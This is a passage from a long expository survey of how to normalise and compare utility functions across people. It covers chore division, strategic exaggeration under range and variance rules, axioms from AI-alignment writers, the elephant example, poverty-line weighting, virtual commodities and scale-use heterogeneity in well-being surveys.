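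They compare it with a rule in the style of Kalai and Smorodinsky, which does normalise over whole allocations. In a positive problem, this rule gives everyone who can gain the same share of the most they could get. In a negative problem, it gives everyone the same share of the worst they could suffer. Its flaw is that a person's value for a task they don't do can affect the result. With only the cleaning and the cooking to divide, the worst case is −4 for Ana and −3 for Ben, and the rule has Ana do all the cleaning and a thirteenth of the cooking. If Ben's value for cleaning falls from −2 to −5, his worst case becomes −6, and his current burden is a smaller share of that worst case. The rule then has him do all the cooking and a thirteenth of the cleaning, so he is given some of the cleaning because he dislikes it more.

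The competitive division avoids this, but in negative problems it often gives several answers. When λ = −1, the fee is a third chore and there are four competitive results, ranging from −1 for Ana and −2 for Ben to −2.5 for Ana and −0.83 for Ben. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest the one with the largest product of burdens, which gives each person −1.5. Minimising the product would be a mistake, because it is zero whenever one person does no work.

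Some of the difficulty comes from burdens themselves rather than from any one rule. Suppose two people each have an easy task that is a burden of 1 to them and would be a burden of 4 to the other, and each does their own. Then the first person's task shrinks to a ninth. Doing half of each task would now be a burden of (4/9 + 1)/2, or 13/18, to the second person. If the group promises that nobody will do worse than with this equal share, the second person can refuse to do more than 13/18 of their own task. The first person then has to do the remaining 5/18, a burden of 20/18, and is worse off than before their own task shrank.

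## Exaggeration, duplicated outcomes and unattainable wishes, since the 2010s

In the 2010s, writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, asked how a single system could act on several people's utility functions. Such a system has to learn the functions, often from the people themselves, who can misreport their preferences. It also needs a list of outcomes over which to normalise the functions, and that list can contain the same outcome twice or an outcome that nobody will ever get.

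### Exaggerating under the range rule

Suppose Dan joins Ana and Ben. His utilities over (A, B, C, D) are (10, 9.5, 0, 0), so he likes A only slightly more than B. Under the range rule, A gets 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and B gets 0.1 + 1 + 0.95 = 2.05, so the group picks B. If Ana claims that B is worth nothing to her, B's total falls to 1.95 and the group picks A. The lie raises her utility from 0.1 to 1 on her true zero-to-one scale.

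In *Comparing Utilities* (2020), Abram Demski thought the best strategy under the range rule is to choose a threshold and report 0 for everything below it and 1 for everything above. The rule then becomes approval voting, in which voters only mark each candidate as acceptable or not.

The earlier argument about a newcomer with a tiny weight shows where the threshold lies. The newcomer's chance of changing the group's choice between two outcomes is proportional to the gap in their reported utilities v, while what they gain depends on the gap in their true utilities u. If every pair of outcomes is equally likely to be close to a tie, the expected gain over all pairs is proportional to

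Σ v(o) · [u(o) − mean u].

When v must stay between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if the newcomer reports 1 for every outcome above their average and 0 for every outcome below it. Ana's average is 2.75, so she should report (1, 0, 0, 0), as she did. Someone with true values of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 should report the 0.6 as 1 and the 0.4 as 0.

A system that could read people's preferences directly would prevent them from lying, but they would still do better, by their present preferences, if they came to have extreme ones. Demski suggests that political outrage and black-and-white thinking may be a real-life parallel.

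### When honesty pays under the variance rule

Demski reports that the variance rule is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting, if everyone agrees on how probable the outcomes are. Pushing values to the extremes raises their variance, and therefore the divisor.

The sum above supports part of this claim. If the variance of v is fixed instead of its range, the sum is largest when v is a positive affine transformation of u, which is an honest report. With equal weights on the four outcomes, Ana's honest function gives 16.82 and the exaggerated (10, 0, 0, 0) gives 16.74. Exaggerating widens the gap between A and B, but it narrows the gaps between A and the other two outcomes and erases her preference for B over them. It lowers the sum by only about 0.5%, so a little knowledge about which outcomes are in contention could easily make exaggerating worthwhile.

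Honesty is best here only because the variance gives all outcomes equal weight and Ana considers all pairs equally likely to tie. More generally, honesty is best only if the chance of a close tie between two outcomes is proportional to the product of their weights in the variance. Shared beliefs don't guarantee this. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that D has no chance of winning, but the rule still gives D a quarter of the weight. Each can then lower the variance of their reported utilities by rating D at the average of their other three outcomes, which is 3.67 for Ana and 6.67 for Ben. Her normalised gap between A and B grows from 2.14 to 2.31 and his from 2 to 2.45, so the group switches from A to B, as it did when we deleted D. D also comes second, slightly ahead of A, although neither Ana nor Ben likes it.

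The argument also assumes that people don't know what others will report. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, mentions this restriction and adds that no normalisation can prevent lying if it has no dictator and always gives Pareto-efficient results. For example, Ben may know that Ana will report honestly and that the contest is between A and B. If he reports (0, 2, 1, 1), his gap between them becomes 2.83 and B wins, even if he and Ana agree that all four outcomes are equally probable. If Ana anticipates this and reports (2, 0, 1, 1), all four outcomes tie, including D.

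Research on quadratic voting, where casting v votes costs v², states the assumption more exactly. According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proved in 2018 that a price for votes leads to the utilitarian choice if and only if it is quadratic, assuming that voters agree on the probability that an extra vote will change the outcome, which is different from agreeing on how probable each outcome is. Their result covers choices between two options, with payments in real money. The variance rule is closer to a later version in which everyone gets the same budget of credits, because it makes the squared distances from each person's average add up to the same amount, and each person decides only how to spread that amount over the outcomes.

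Demski passes on two warnings from Jameson Quinn, a voting theorist active on LessWrong. Quinn thinks that voters in practice are far from sharing the same beliefs about elections, and that quadratic voting encourages an especially bad kind of strategic voting. He also thinks we should judge a voting method by how good its results are, not by whether it gets people to vote honestly. Demski did not follow Quinn's whole argument but came away thinking that the range rule is probably better in practice, because approval voting works decently even when everyone votes strategically.

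The examples fit that judgement. If Ana, Ben and Dan all use their thresholds under the range rule, A and B tie at 2. Their true sums are 2 and 2.05, so choosing either one loses at most 0.05. Under the variance rule, strategic reports made D tie with every other option. Two small cases can't establish a general pattern, but they show that a rule can resist one kind of exaggeration and still give bad results under another.

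### From a random outcome to the best one

Armstrong's favourite was the max-mean rule, which divides by the difference between a person's highest and average utility. The average is what the person can expect if a system acts at random, and the maximum is what they get if it does its best for them. In his view, the job of any agent with a single utility function is to raise utility from the average to the maximum. A system that knew nothing about Ana's preferences would give her 2.75 on average, so she gains 7.25 if it learns them, while Ben gains 5 if it learns his.

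He saw no comparable reason to count the worst outcome, and worried that counting it would invite extortion. But his rule still gives far more influence to people who dread a single outcome than to people who long for one.

### Mirror images, copies and irrelevant details

In *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, Armstrong lists conditions for normalising a single agent's possible utility functions, a setting he chose because nobody there can extort anyone else. Some of them are basic. The result should change smoothly as the weights on the functions change, each function's scale should not depend on the others, and relabelling the options should make no difference. Many rules pass, so he adds four more demanding axioms, which for a group of people amount to the following:

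- Reflection: if someone's preferences are exactly reversed, their scale factor stays the same.
- Indifference to cloned outcomes: if everyone is indifferent between two outcomes, deleting one of them changes nothing.
- Weak irrelevance: if people will see one of two versions of a situation before acting, and nobody cares which, ruling out one version changes nothing.
- Strong irrelevance: the same holds when a third, genuinely different situation is also possible.

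With equal weight on every option, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Reflection | Cloned outcomes | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Max-mean | no | no | yes | yes |
| Sen's sum rule (mean minus minimum) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Variance | yes | no | yes | no |
| Mean absolute difference | yes | no | no | no |

The last two rows differ because of how irrelevant details affect the divisors. Suppose Ana and Ben will see a document in blue or black ink, with equal probability, before the group acts. A policy can now specify one outcome for each colour, so there are sixteen policies instead of four. This halves everyone's variance, so nobody gains relative to anyone else. The variance rule therefore passes the weak axiom, but it fails the strong one, as in the earlier ink example, where the colour varied in only one of two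 situations. The mean absolute difference fails even the weak axiom, because it falls to 80% of its former value for Ana and to 75% for Ben.

Listing an outcome more than once can change the group's decision. If A appears twice on Ana and Ben's list, the gap between A and B under the variance rule becomes 1.89 for her and 2.04 for him, so A loses, though it won when it was listed once. Under the max-mean rule, B wins when A is listed once, but A wins when it is listed three times, because the copies bring Ana's average closer to her maximum and take Ben's further from his. Whoever writes the list can exploit either effect. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warned that rules that consider all possible actions are often impractical, and that an adversary could exploit the listing. The commenter thought that some kind of variance would suit a rule that has to work from samples.

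If the copies share the original's weight, they have no effect on any of these rules, but somebody then has to decide which entries are copies. For example, an action that leads to twenty later choices could count as one option or as twenty.

The range rule satisfies all four axioms because it depends only on the two ends of a person's scale. For the same reason, a single disaster like E can multiply Ben's divisor by ten, and no axiom in the table tests for this. The axioms therefore favour rules that ignore irrelevant information, even if those rules also ignore information that might matter.

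Armstrong identifies one easy case, in which two utility functions are mirror images. If Ben's function were (1, 10, 0, 0), swapping A and B would turn it into Ana's, and every rule in the table would give both functions the same scale factor.

### Choosing someone at random to set the scale

The max-mean rule depends on what it means to act at random, and a random action may be one that no member of the group would ever choose. A comment under *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested a better starting point: pick one of the utility functions at random and do what is best according to it. For people, this amounts to letting a randomly chosen person decide. A later LessWrong post used it to replace the average in the max-mean rule, so that each person's scale factor is

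max u − (average of u over every member's favourite outcome).

Duplicating outcomes doesn't affect this method, because it never counts outcomes. If Ana rates A at 10 and B at 1, while Ben rates A at 0 and B at 10, her scale factor is 10 − (10 + 1)/2 = 4.5 and his is 10 − (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Dividing by these factors makes the gap between A and B equal to 2 for both people, so the two outcomes tie. With two people, their favourites always tie.

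A commenter objected that a randomly chosen person would never pick an option that is everyone's second choice, however good a compromise it is. The reply was that the random choice only sets the scale, and the group still picks the outcome with the highest sum. Suppose three people have different favourites, worth 1 to themselves and 0 to the others, and a shared second choice worth 0.5 to each. A random choice gives each person 1/3 on average, so everyone's scale factor is 2/3. Dividing by this gives each favourite a sum of 1.5 and the compromise a sum of 2.25, so the compromise wins. The reply is correct, and the objection applies only to letting a random person decide. Methods that do use chance can also allow compromise. Heitzig and Simmons describe two in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, which they say promote consensus and give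 everyone equal effective power even if people vote strategically.

One of the rule's more serious faults is that it gives people a reason to lie, even though letting a random person decide does not. Ben likes B and C equally, so he loses nothing by naming C as his favourite. This raises Ana's scale factor to 5 and lowers her gap between A and B to 1.8, so B wins.

The rule also counts majorities twice. Suppose nine people want X and a tenth person wants Y. Picking a random person's favourite gives X with a probability of 90%, so the scale factor is 0.1 for each of the nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Together the nine have 81 times the tenth person's influence, instead of nine times. Someone who is equally happy with each person's favourite has a scale factor of zero, even if they dread other outcomes.

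### The wish for an elephant

The LessWrong participant who described dividing by expected utility in August 2025 noticed another problem. Suppose everyone in a group wants as much food as possible, though each extra portion matters less. One person also longs for a pet elephant, but the group never provides it because that would leave too little food for the others. Normalisation reduces the weight of that person's other wishes to make room for the elephant, so the group gives them less food than everybody else, even though their wish for an elephant has taken nothing from anyone.

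For example, suppose Leo and Mia share 100 units of food, and x units are worth √x to either of them. The list of outcomes also includes trading all the food for an elephant, worth 20 to Mia and 0 to Leo, which is unattainable because nobody has an elephant to sell. For the rules that need a measure over outcomes, the elephant outcome has 10% of the weight, and the rest is spread evenly over all divisions of the food.

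The sum √x / s_Leo + √(100 − x) / s_Mia is largest when Leo's food and Mia's food are in the ratio s_Mia² to s_Leo². The results are:

| Rule | Leo's scale factor | Mia's scale factor | Leo's food | Mia's food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (weighted) | 6 | 8 | 64 | 36 |
| Variance | 3 | 4.58 | 70 | 30 |
| Range | 10 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Max-mean | 4 | 12 | 90 | 10 |

Without the elephant on the list, every rule would give each of them 50 units. If the elephant's weight falls from 10% to 1%, Mia loses little under the total rule, which gives her 48.5 units, or the variance rule, which gives her 45. Under the range rule she still gets 20, because that rule has no weights. Under the max-mean rule she gets only 6, because her average falls further below the value she gives the elephant.

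Mia's preferences can't settle whether this is unfair to her, because they don't show whether she cares less than Leo about food or just cares a great deal about elephants. The same problem arose with Ben's horror of E. A similar LessWrong exchange concerned two people with the same preferences, except that one also strongly wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd. A defender of normalising argued that someone who wants this above all else will be too troubled to enjoy half an ice cream as much as the other person, so the other should perhaps get more. A critic answered that a utility function represents preferences, not happiness.

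The rules also give Mia a reason to hide her wish or give it up. If she stops wanting an elephant, her share under the range rule rises from 20 to 50 units, and she loses nothing she would have got. Giving up an extreme preference in this way is the opposite of exaggeration, which makes middling preferences extreme.

### Counting only attainable outcomes

The obvious remedy is to exclude outcomes that people can't have from the calculation. A commenter on *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* argued that removing an impossible outcome shouldn't have much effect. Otherwise somebody could rig the result by listing impossible outcomes that one side finds wonderful or terrible and the other hardly cares about. For Leo and Mia, the remedy restores equal shares as long as they can't get an elephant.

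Suppose somebody offers them an elephant for all 100 units of food. Under the range rule, the best division of the food has a sum of 1.12 and the elephant has 1, so the group declines. But the offer has made the elephant attainable, which cuts Mia's share from 50 units to 20. Letting a random person set the scale gives the same result, because Mia would buy the elephant if she could choose. The participant who raised the elephant case also objected that nobody was ever going to hold the lottery to pick that person, so this method too relies on outcomes that won't happen.

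Counting only what the group will actually choose is too restrictive. If a system knows in advance what it will do, one outcome has all the probability. Dividing each person's utility by its expected value then gives everyone 1 in that outcome, so whatever the system chose would appear to have the highest possible total. The range and variance rules would also fail, because their divisors are all zero when there is only one outcome.

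The commenter on Armstrong's axioms also saw an argument against the remedy, which is that before people know which outcomes are possible, a Pareto-efficient way of combining their preferences can't depend on what turns out to be possible. For example, suppose there is an even chance that someone will offer Leo and Mia an elephant. If they recompute the range each time, Mia gets 20 units and Leo gets 80 with an offer, and each gets 50 without one. Mia's expected utility is 5.77 and Leo's is 8.01. If they agreed beforehand on a scale that doesn't depend on the offer, with 35 units for her and 65 for him in either case, both would be better off, with expected utilities of 5.92 and 8.06.

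The broad approach provides such a scale. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to average the range, or another measure of spread, over all the sets of options a decision-maker might face, weighting each set by its probability under the fundamental prior. With an even chance of an offer, Mia's average range is 15 and Leo's is 10. Mia then gets about 31 units when there is no offer. When there is an offer, buying the elephant gives a sum of 1.33, compared with 1.20 for the best division of the food, so they buy it and Leo goes hungry.

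How much food Mia gets now depends on how likely people think the offer is. If its probability is 10%, she gets 45 units of food when no elephant is for sale. If the offer is certain, her scale factor returns to 20, the group declines the elephant, and she gets 20 units.

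## Comparing utilities through an outside unit, up to 2026

Mia's wish for an elephant could cost her food because the group worked out her scale factor from a list of outcomes. Another way to fix a unit is to choose one change that counts equally for everybody, and to set the difference it makes to each person's utility to 1. If the change leads from outcome x to outcome y, the scale factor is

s(u) = u(y) − u(x).

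Adding a constant to u raises u(x) and u(y) equally, so their difference, s, stays the same. Doubling u doubles s. If everyone strictly prefers y to x, s is also positive for everyone. It then meets all three conditions for a safe divisor, and the rule avoids both failures of the total rule.

The following table shows what happens to Ana and Ben, whose utilities over (A, B, C, D) are (10, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 10, 0), when the change comes from their own list:

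| Change that counts as 1 | Ana's scale factor | Ben's scale factor | Sum for A | Sum for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D to B | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| D to an even chance of A and B | 5.5 | 5 | 1.82 | 2.18 |
| D to A with probability 4/9, otherwise B | 5 | 5.56 | 2 | 2 |
| D to A | 10 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| B to A | 9 | −10 | 1.11 | −0.89 |

Ben is indifferent between D and A, so the change between them can't serve as his unit, even though he has clear preferences about other things. He dislikes the change from B to A, so dividing by its value of −10 reverses the sign of his utilities. Both people like the first three changes, so any of these can serve as a unit, but one favours A, another favours B and the third makes them tie. Choosing a unit from the list therefore in effect chooses the winner. The unit needs to come from outside the dispute, with some independent reason to count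 it equally for both people.

For Leo and Mia, who both value x units of food at √x, the outside unit could be the change from no food to one unit of food. Both scale factors are then 1, and the food is split equally whether or not an elephant is on the list. But this assumes that the first unit of food matters as much to Mia as to Leo, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

### The smallest difference a person can notice

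In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest perceptible increase in pleasure as the unit. He took these increases to be equal for everyone, and called this "a first principle incapable of proof". Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, illustrates the limits of perception with someone who likes two spoons of sugar in their coffee. They may prefer 2 spoons to 1.9 but be unable to tell 2 from 1.95, or 1.95 from 1.9.

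Ng tried to derive Edgeworth's principle from more basic premises. The main one is that, in a group with an even number of members, x is better than y if at least half prefer x and nobody prefers y. Some members may be slightly worse off under x, as long as they can't perceive the loss. Now suppose half the group gains exactly one just noticeable step and the other half loses one. If the gains were slightly larger and the losses slightly smaller, the change would be an improvement under this premise, and in the opposite case it would be a deterioration. If social welfare varies smoothly with people's utilities, the exact one-step change must therefore leave it the same.

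Two such changes are enough to show that everyone's steps count equally:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first change | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| After the second change | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

In each change, two people gain a step and two lose one, so welfare stays the same. Overall, person 1 has gained two steps, person 4 has lost two, and the others are back where they began. We could have chosen any two people, so the group must rank outcomes by the unweighted sum of everyone's steps.

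The premise already contains most of the conclusion, because it lets any preference people can perceive override an equal number of losses they can't. Suppose Ana prefers A to B by 18 perceptible steps, and Ben prefers B to A by only 5. A wins, even if Ana perceives more steps only because her perception is finer, and each step matters more to Ben. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) list Arrow among the critics of this approach and say it is far from obvious that different people's perceptions are comparable.

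Ng replies to general scepticism about comparisons between people with an extreme case. Most people would agree that you prefer an ant bite to being thrown into boiling water at least a hundred times as strongly as he prefers to avoid an ant bite. This is good reason to think some comparisons make sense, but it doesn't show that noticeable steps are the right way to make them.

Steps also fit badly with utilities derived from gambles. Suppose someone has utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for three outcomes, so they are indifferent between the middle outcome and an even chance of the other two. They perceive 20 steps from the worst outcome to the middle one, but only 5 from the middle to the best. Counting steps gives utilities of 0, 20 and 25, which makes the middle outcome much better than the even chance, now worth only 12.5. The group could keep the original utilities and use one step as the unit,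 but it would have to choose which step, since the steps differ in size. The theory of gambles also requires transitive preferences, which the coffee drinker doesn't have.

### Money

Dollars are easier to count than sensations. If Ana would pay up to $900 to get A instead of B, and Ben would pay up to $1,000 to get B instead of A, then B wins by $100.

However, equal sums of money needn't mean equal welfare. Suppose Ana has $10,000, Ben has $100,000, and the logarithm of wealth measures welfare for both. Paying $900 would lower Ana's welfare by 0.094, while paying $1,000 would lower Ben's by 0.010, so the payment Ana is willing to make represents about nine times as much welfare as Ben's. Fleurbaey and Zuber recount that Luce and Raiffa made a similar point against the zero-to-one scale, using small gambles over $1 by a rich person and a poor person.

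A dollar isn't a constant unit of utility even for one person if an extra dollar is worth less to them as they get richer. A rule that uses money to compare people therefore has to state the levels of wealth at which an extra dollar counts equally for each of them.

### Equal slopes at the poverty line

Fleurbaey and Zuber choose the poverty line. They divide each person's utility function by its slope at that line, so that a little extra consumption there counts the same for everyone. If z is the poverty line and u′(z) is the slope, the group maximises the expected value of

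Σ uᵢ(xᵢ) / uᵢ′(z),

where xᵢ is what person i consumes. For example, take one person who is indifferent to risk and has the utility function x, and a cautious person whose function is √x. With the line at $100, the slopes there are 1 and 1/20, so the normalised functions are x and 20√x. An extra dollar then counts as follows:

| Consumption | Cautious person | Person indifferent to risk |
|---|---|---|
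| $25 | 2 | 1 |
| $100 | 1 | 1 |
| $400 | 0.5 | 1 |

Being more cautious therefore raises a person's priority if they are poor and lowers it if they are not. Nobody above the line has priority over somebody below it.

The first argument for the rule assumes that individuals and society all maximise expected utility and that nobody enjoys risk. It then needs only two axioms:

- Pareto: society prefers whatever some people prefer and nobody opposes.
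- Transfers to the poor: moving an amount from someone above the poverty line to someone below it, with both staying on their own side, never makes things worse.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the first axiom implies that outcomes are ranked by a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose Ana's weight times her slope at the line is greater than Ben's weight times his. If she is just above the line and he is just below it, a small transfer from her to him lowers the sum, which breaks the second axiom. If Ben's product is greater, the same happens with their positions swapped. The products must therefore be equal, so each person's weight is inversely proportional to their slope.

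The range rule violates the second axiom. If consumption can range from $0 to $900, an extra dollar on the zero-to-one scale is worth about 0.00118 to the cautious person at $200 and 0.00111 to the other person at $90. The range rule would therefore take money from the person below the poverty line and give it to the one above. Fleurbaey and Zuber's rule never does that, but it doesn't approve every transfer from richer to poorer. If the cautious person has $400 and the other has $500, moving a dollar to the cautious person adds 0.5 to the total and subtracts 1, so the rule rejects the transfer. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that no rule can approve all such transfers and also satisfy the Pareto axiom, unless everyone's utility functions are essentially the same.

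Their rule also limits inequality when people share a total amount. With $150 to divide, the cautious person gets $100 and the other gets $50. With $300, the cautious person still gets $100 and the other gets $200. In general, everyone reaches the line if the total is large enough, and otherwise nobody exceeds it. For some preferences, the range rule gives nearly everything to one person.

A second argument allows people to enjoy risk and also compares groups with different members. Besides a version of the Pareto axiom, it assumes a critical level of consumption at which adding one more person makes no difference to social welfare if everyone else is at that level too. It also assumes that if everybody always has the same consumption, replacing a member with a more cautious person never improves matters. These assumptions lead to the normalised function

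[u(x) − u(z)] / u′(z),

where z is now the critical level. Everyone's utility is 0 there, so the rule fixes the zero as well as the unit. Suppose a coin toss gives either $64 or $144, and z is $100. Its expected value is 4 for the person who is indifferent to risk and 0 for the cautious one, so society is better off if the first person faces it.

Fleurbaey and Zuber argue that no way of normalising these functions gives everyone the same expected utility from every shared risk, so some people always do better than others. This is their reply to the possible objection that caution isn't a misfortune.

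The weights depend heavily on where the line is. At $400, the cautious person's slope is 1/40 instead of 1/20, so moving the line there doubles that person's weight relative to the other's. The rule also assumes that everybody would benefit from extra consumption at the line. It can't normalise the utility of someone who wouldn't, even if they would suffer badly with less.

### Virtual commodities

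In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (August 2026), Caradonna and Raines ask more generally when we can treat several people's utility functions as measurements in the same unit. Luce and Raiffa had complained that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure. Caradonna and Raines show that it needn't be physical.

They define a virtual commodity as a family of transformations, one for each amount t. The transformation φₜ turns an outcome x into another outcome φₜ(x), which we can think of as x with t units of the commodity added. Adding nothing must change nothing, and adding t units and then r units must be the same as adding r + t units at once:

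φ₀(x) = x and φᵣ(φₜ(x)) = φᵣ₊ₜ(x),

whenever these additions are possible. The commodity is a unit for a utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every outcome x and every possible t. A group's utility functions are comparable if a single commodity is a unit for all of them.

Their first example has two goods and people whose utility has the form

u(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + v(x₂),

where v can differ from person to person. Economists call such functions quasilinear. Let x₁ be a cash payment that everyone receives and x₂ the size of a public park, and suppose that v is 6√x₂ for Ana and 2√x₂ for Ben. The transformation φₜ adds t to the payment, which raises both people's utility by t wherever they start. Enlarging the park from 4 hectares to 9 raises Ana's utility by 6 and Ben's by 2, so it is worth six units of the payment to her and two to him.

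A commodity can measure a person's preferences only if more of it is always better and adding the same amount of it to two outcomes never changes which one the person prefers. When both conditions hold, the commodity determines the person's utility function except for an added constant. Conversely, every smooth utility function has such a unit, and usually has many. For someone with utility x₁ + x₂, the unit could be one more of the first good, one more of the second, or half a unit more of each.

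So the definition matters only when people have to share a unit. Caradonna and Raines prove that, apart from a regularity condition, a group's functions share a unit exactly when, for every possible outcome, some small change raises everyone's utility at the same rate. This means that a weighted sum of the functions' gradients is never zero if the weights, which may be negative, add up to 1.

Some groups fail this test. Suppose two people have the same preferences, but we write one person's function as u and the other's as u³. A change that raises u at a rate of 1 raises u³ at a rate of 3u², so the rates can't match at every level. A group also fails if no change raises everyone's utility. If A and B were the only outcomes, anything that helped Ana would hurt Ben, and they would have no common unit without another good such as money. The commodity can't serve as the common unit if even one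 person is indifferent to it.

With all four outcomes, Ana and Ben pass the test. Each of the first three changes in the table at the start of this section gives them a common unit, if we let people move probability from D to the better outcome or lottery. Passing the test doesn't determine the exchange rate between their utilities.

Once the unit is fixed, four axioms require the group to rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities. The ranking must depend only on differences in utility measured in that unit. The ranking of any two outcomes must depend only on people's utilities from those two. The ranking must also satisfy the strong Pareto condition and treat people symmetrically. Arrow's impossibility result doesn't apply, because the group can use the sizes of people's gains and losses as well as their rankings. Introducing an outcome like E doesn't change how the other outcomes rank,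 as long as the unit stays the same.

### Three familiar rules as three units

Caradonna and Raines apply this to lotteries over sums of money, where everyone prefers more money to less. Three rules from earlier in the debate turn out to be sums in different units:

| Adding the commodity | Functions to add | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moves probability between prizes in a fixed direction that everyone likes | Expected utilities, each divided by what the move is worth to that person | Harsanyi's weighted sum |
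| Moves probability from the smallest prize to the largest | Expected utilities with equal ranges | Relative utilitarianism |
| Multiplies the chances of all prizes except the smallest by the same factor | Logarithms of gains over the smallest prize | The Nash function |

Relative utilitarianism is a special case of Harsanyi's sum in which a particular direction fixes the weights. To see how the choice of direction matters, suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100. On the zero-to-one scale, a cautious person values $50 at 0.8 and another person values it at 0.5. If the unit is a shift in probability from $0 to $100, both people have the same weight. If the shift is from $0 to $50, the cautious person's weight is 0.625 times the other's, because the change is worth more to them. If it is from $50 to $100, the cautious person's weight is 2.5 times the other's. Both people like all three changes,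 and we can describe each change without mentioning anyone's preferences.

The Nash function comes from a proportional change in probabilities. A lottery might give a 50% chance of $0, a 30% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $100. Multiplying the last two chances by 1.1 changes the three to 45%, 33% and 22%. The cautious person's expected utility rises from 0.44 to 0.484 and the other person's from 0.35 to 0.385. Both increase by 10%, so the logarithms of their expected utilities rise by the same amount.

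When preferences are varied enough, Caradonna and Raines prove that the only common units are shifts of probability, proportional changes like this one, and combinations of the two. With three prizes, three people with different attitudes to risk are enough. The combined rules include sums of the form

Σ log(gainᵢ + cᵢ),

for suitable constants cᵢ. If the constants are all zero, this is the Nash function, and as they become very large it approaches a weighted sum of the gains.

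The theorem helps answer Sen and Weymark's doubt about whether expected utility is the right thing to add. The cubes of people's expected utilities represent the same preferences as the expected utilities themselves. But in a varied group the cubes have no common unit, while the expected utilities and their logarithms can have one. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that comparable functions measure what people feel, and they say that choosing between several common units takes further economic or ethical considerations.

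A lot depends on those considerations, because the formula in the theorem also allows a unit that reduces everyone's distance from the largest prize by the same proportion. With that unit, the group has to minimise the product of people's shortfalls from their best outcome. Suppose two people could have either 0.5 each on the zero-to-one scale, or 0.1 and 0.9. The products of their shortfalls are 0.25 and 0.09, so the group prefers the unequal outcome. The Nash function ranks the equal outcome higher, and relative utilitarianism ranks the two equally. All three rules satisfy the four axioms if we accept the unit each one uses.

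The requirement of a common unit does exclude some sums that economists use in practice. In another of Caradonna and Raines's examples, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of them on the first of two goods. A government can tax either good, and each tax raises the same small revenue. One standard way to measure the households' losses is money-metric utility, the income that a household would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as it is. The losses are:

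| Measure of loss | Tax on the first good | Tax on the second good |
|---|---|---|
| Money at current prices | 1 | 1 |
| Money-metric utility, with the first good at twice the price of the second | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| Common unit: a proportional increase in everything a household consumes | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Taxing the second good is better by money-metric utility, and taxing the first is better by the common unit. Caradonna and Raines call the money-metric total incoherent, because no change to a bundle containing one unit of each good would raise all three households' money-metric utilities at the same rate. In their own unit, losing 1% of consumption is equally bad for every household, so a dollar counts half as much for a household with twice the income. Many people would find this fairness judgement reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the definition of a common unit.

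### Do people use rating scales in the same way?

A point on a questionnaire is another possible unit. In many surveys, people rate their satisfaction with their lives on a numerical scale, and researchers compare and average the ratings. This assumes that a point means the same for everyone.

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for every respondent. If two people rate the same thing differently, the difference must come from how they use the scale or from error. Nine questions were visual, such as how dark a circle is or how curved a line is. The other nine described a situation, such as how well someone remembers things, and asked respondents to imagine being in it. The questions came in groups of three, with a low, a middle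 and a high case. Respondents answered on the same 0 to 100 slider they used to rate their own well-being.

The researchers recruited respondents on Mechanical Turk in 2022 and analysed the 3,358 who passed their quality checks. They found that one person's answers are roughly a positive affine transformation of another's, so people's ratings differ in the same two ways as utility functions do. Leaving out errors, a person's rating is

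r = 59.9 + shift + stretch × (w − 59.9),

where w is the rating that respondents would give on average for the same state. The shift has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 7.87 points. The stretch has an average of 1, and 95% of people have a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6. An improvement that raises the average rating by 10 points would therefore raise one person's rating by 4 and another's by 16. If a group added these ratings without adjusting them, the second person would have four times the influence of the first.

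Benjamin and colleagues advise against dividing each person's ratings by their stretch, because even 18 questions give only a rough estimate of it. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.38 across people and an average standard error of 0.27. Some are close to zero, and dividing by them gives extreme results, as it did with Ben's total. The researchers instead adjust statistics for the whole sample, such as averages and variances. This helps research on populations but doesn't give a committee its members' scale factors.

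The adjustment seems to remove real differences in how people use the scale. Respondents rated their height from 0 to 100 and also gave it in feet and inches. With both measures standardised, the coefficient linking them rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after the adjustment, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. In studies of well-being, the adjustment hardly changed how life satisfaction related to age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety.

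The method relies on people using the scale, on average, the same way for well-being as for the calibration questions. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all kinds of question, so a correction based on circles and lines misses much of the variation. Questions about imagined situations are closer to well-being, but respondents may fill in missing details from their own lives. The sample was also younger and better educated than the US population. In The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), an interim evaluation ahead of a revised paper, reviewer Caspar Kaiser called the work a "major methodological innovation".

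Kaiser has also studied whether a point is worth the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, found in experiments that most people come close to using the scale evenly. They then reproduced 73 economics papers on well-being and found that plausible uneven spacings could change the sign of about 25% of the estimated effects. The signs for income and unemployment were fairly robust, but the size of one effect relative to the other varied substantially. This is a problem for estimating an exchange rate, which is a ratio of this kind.

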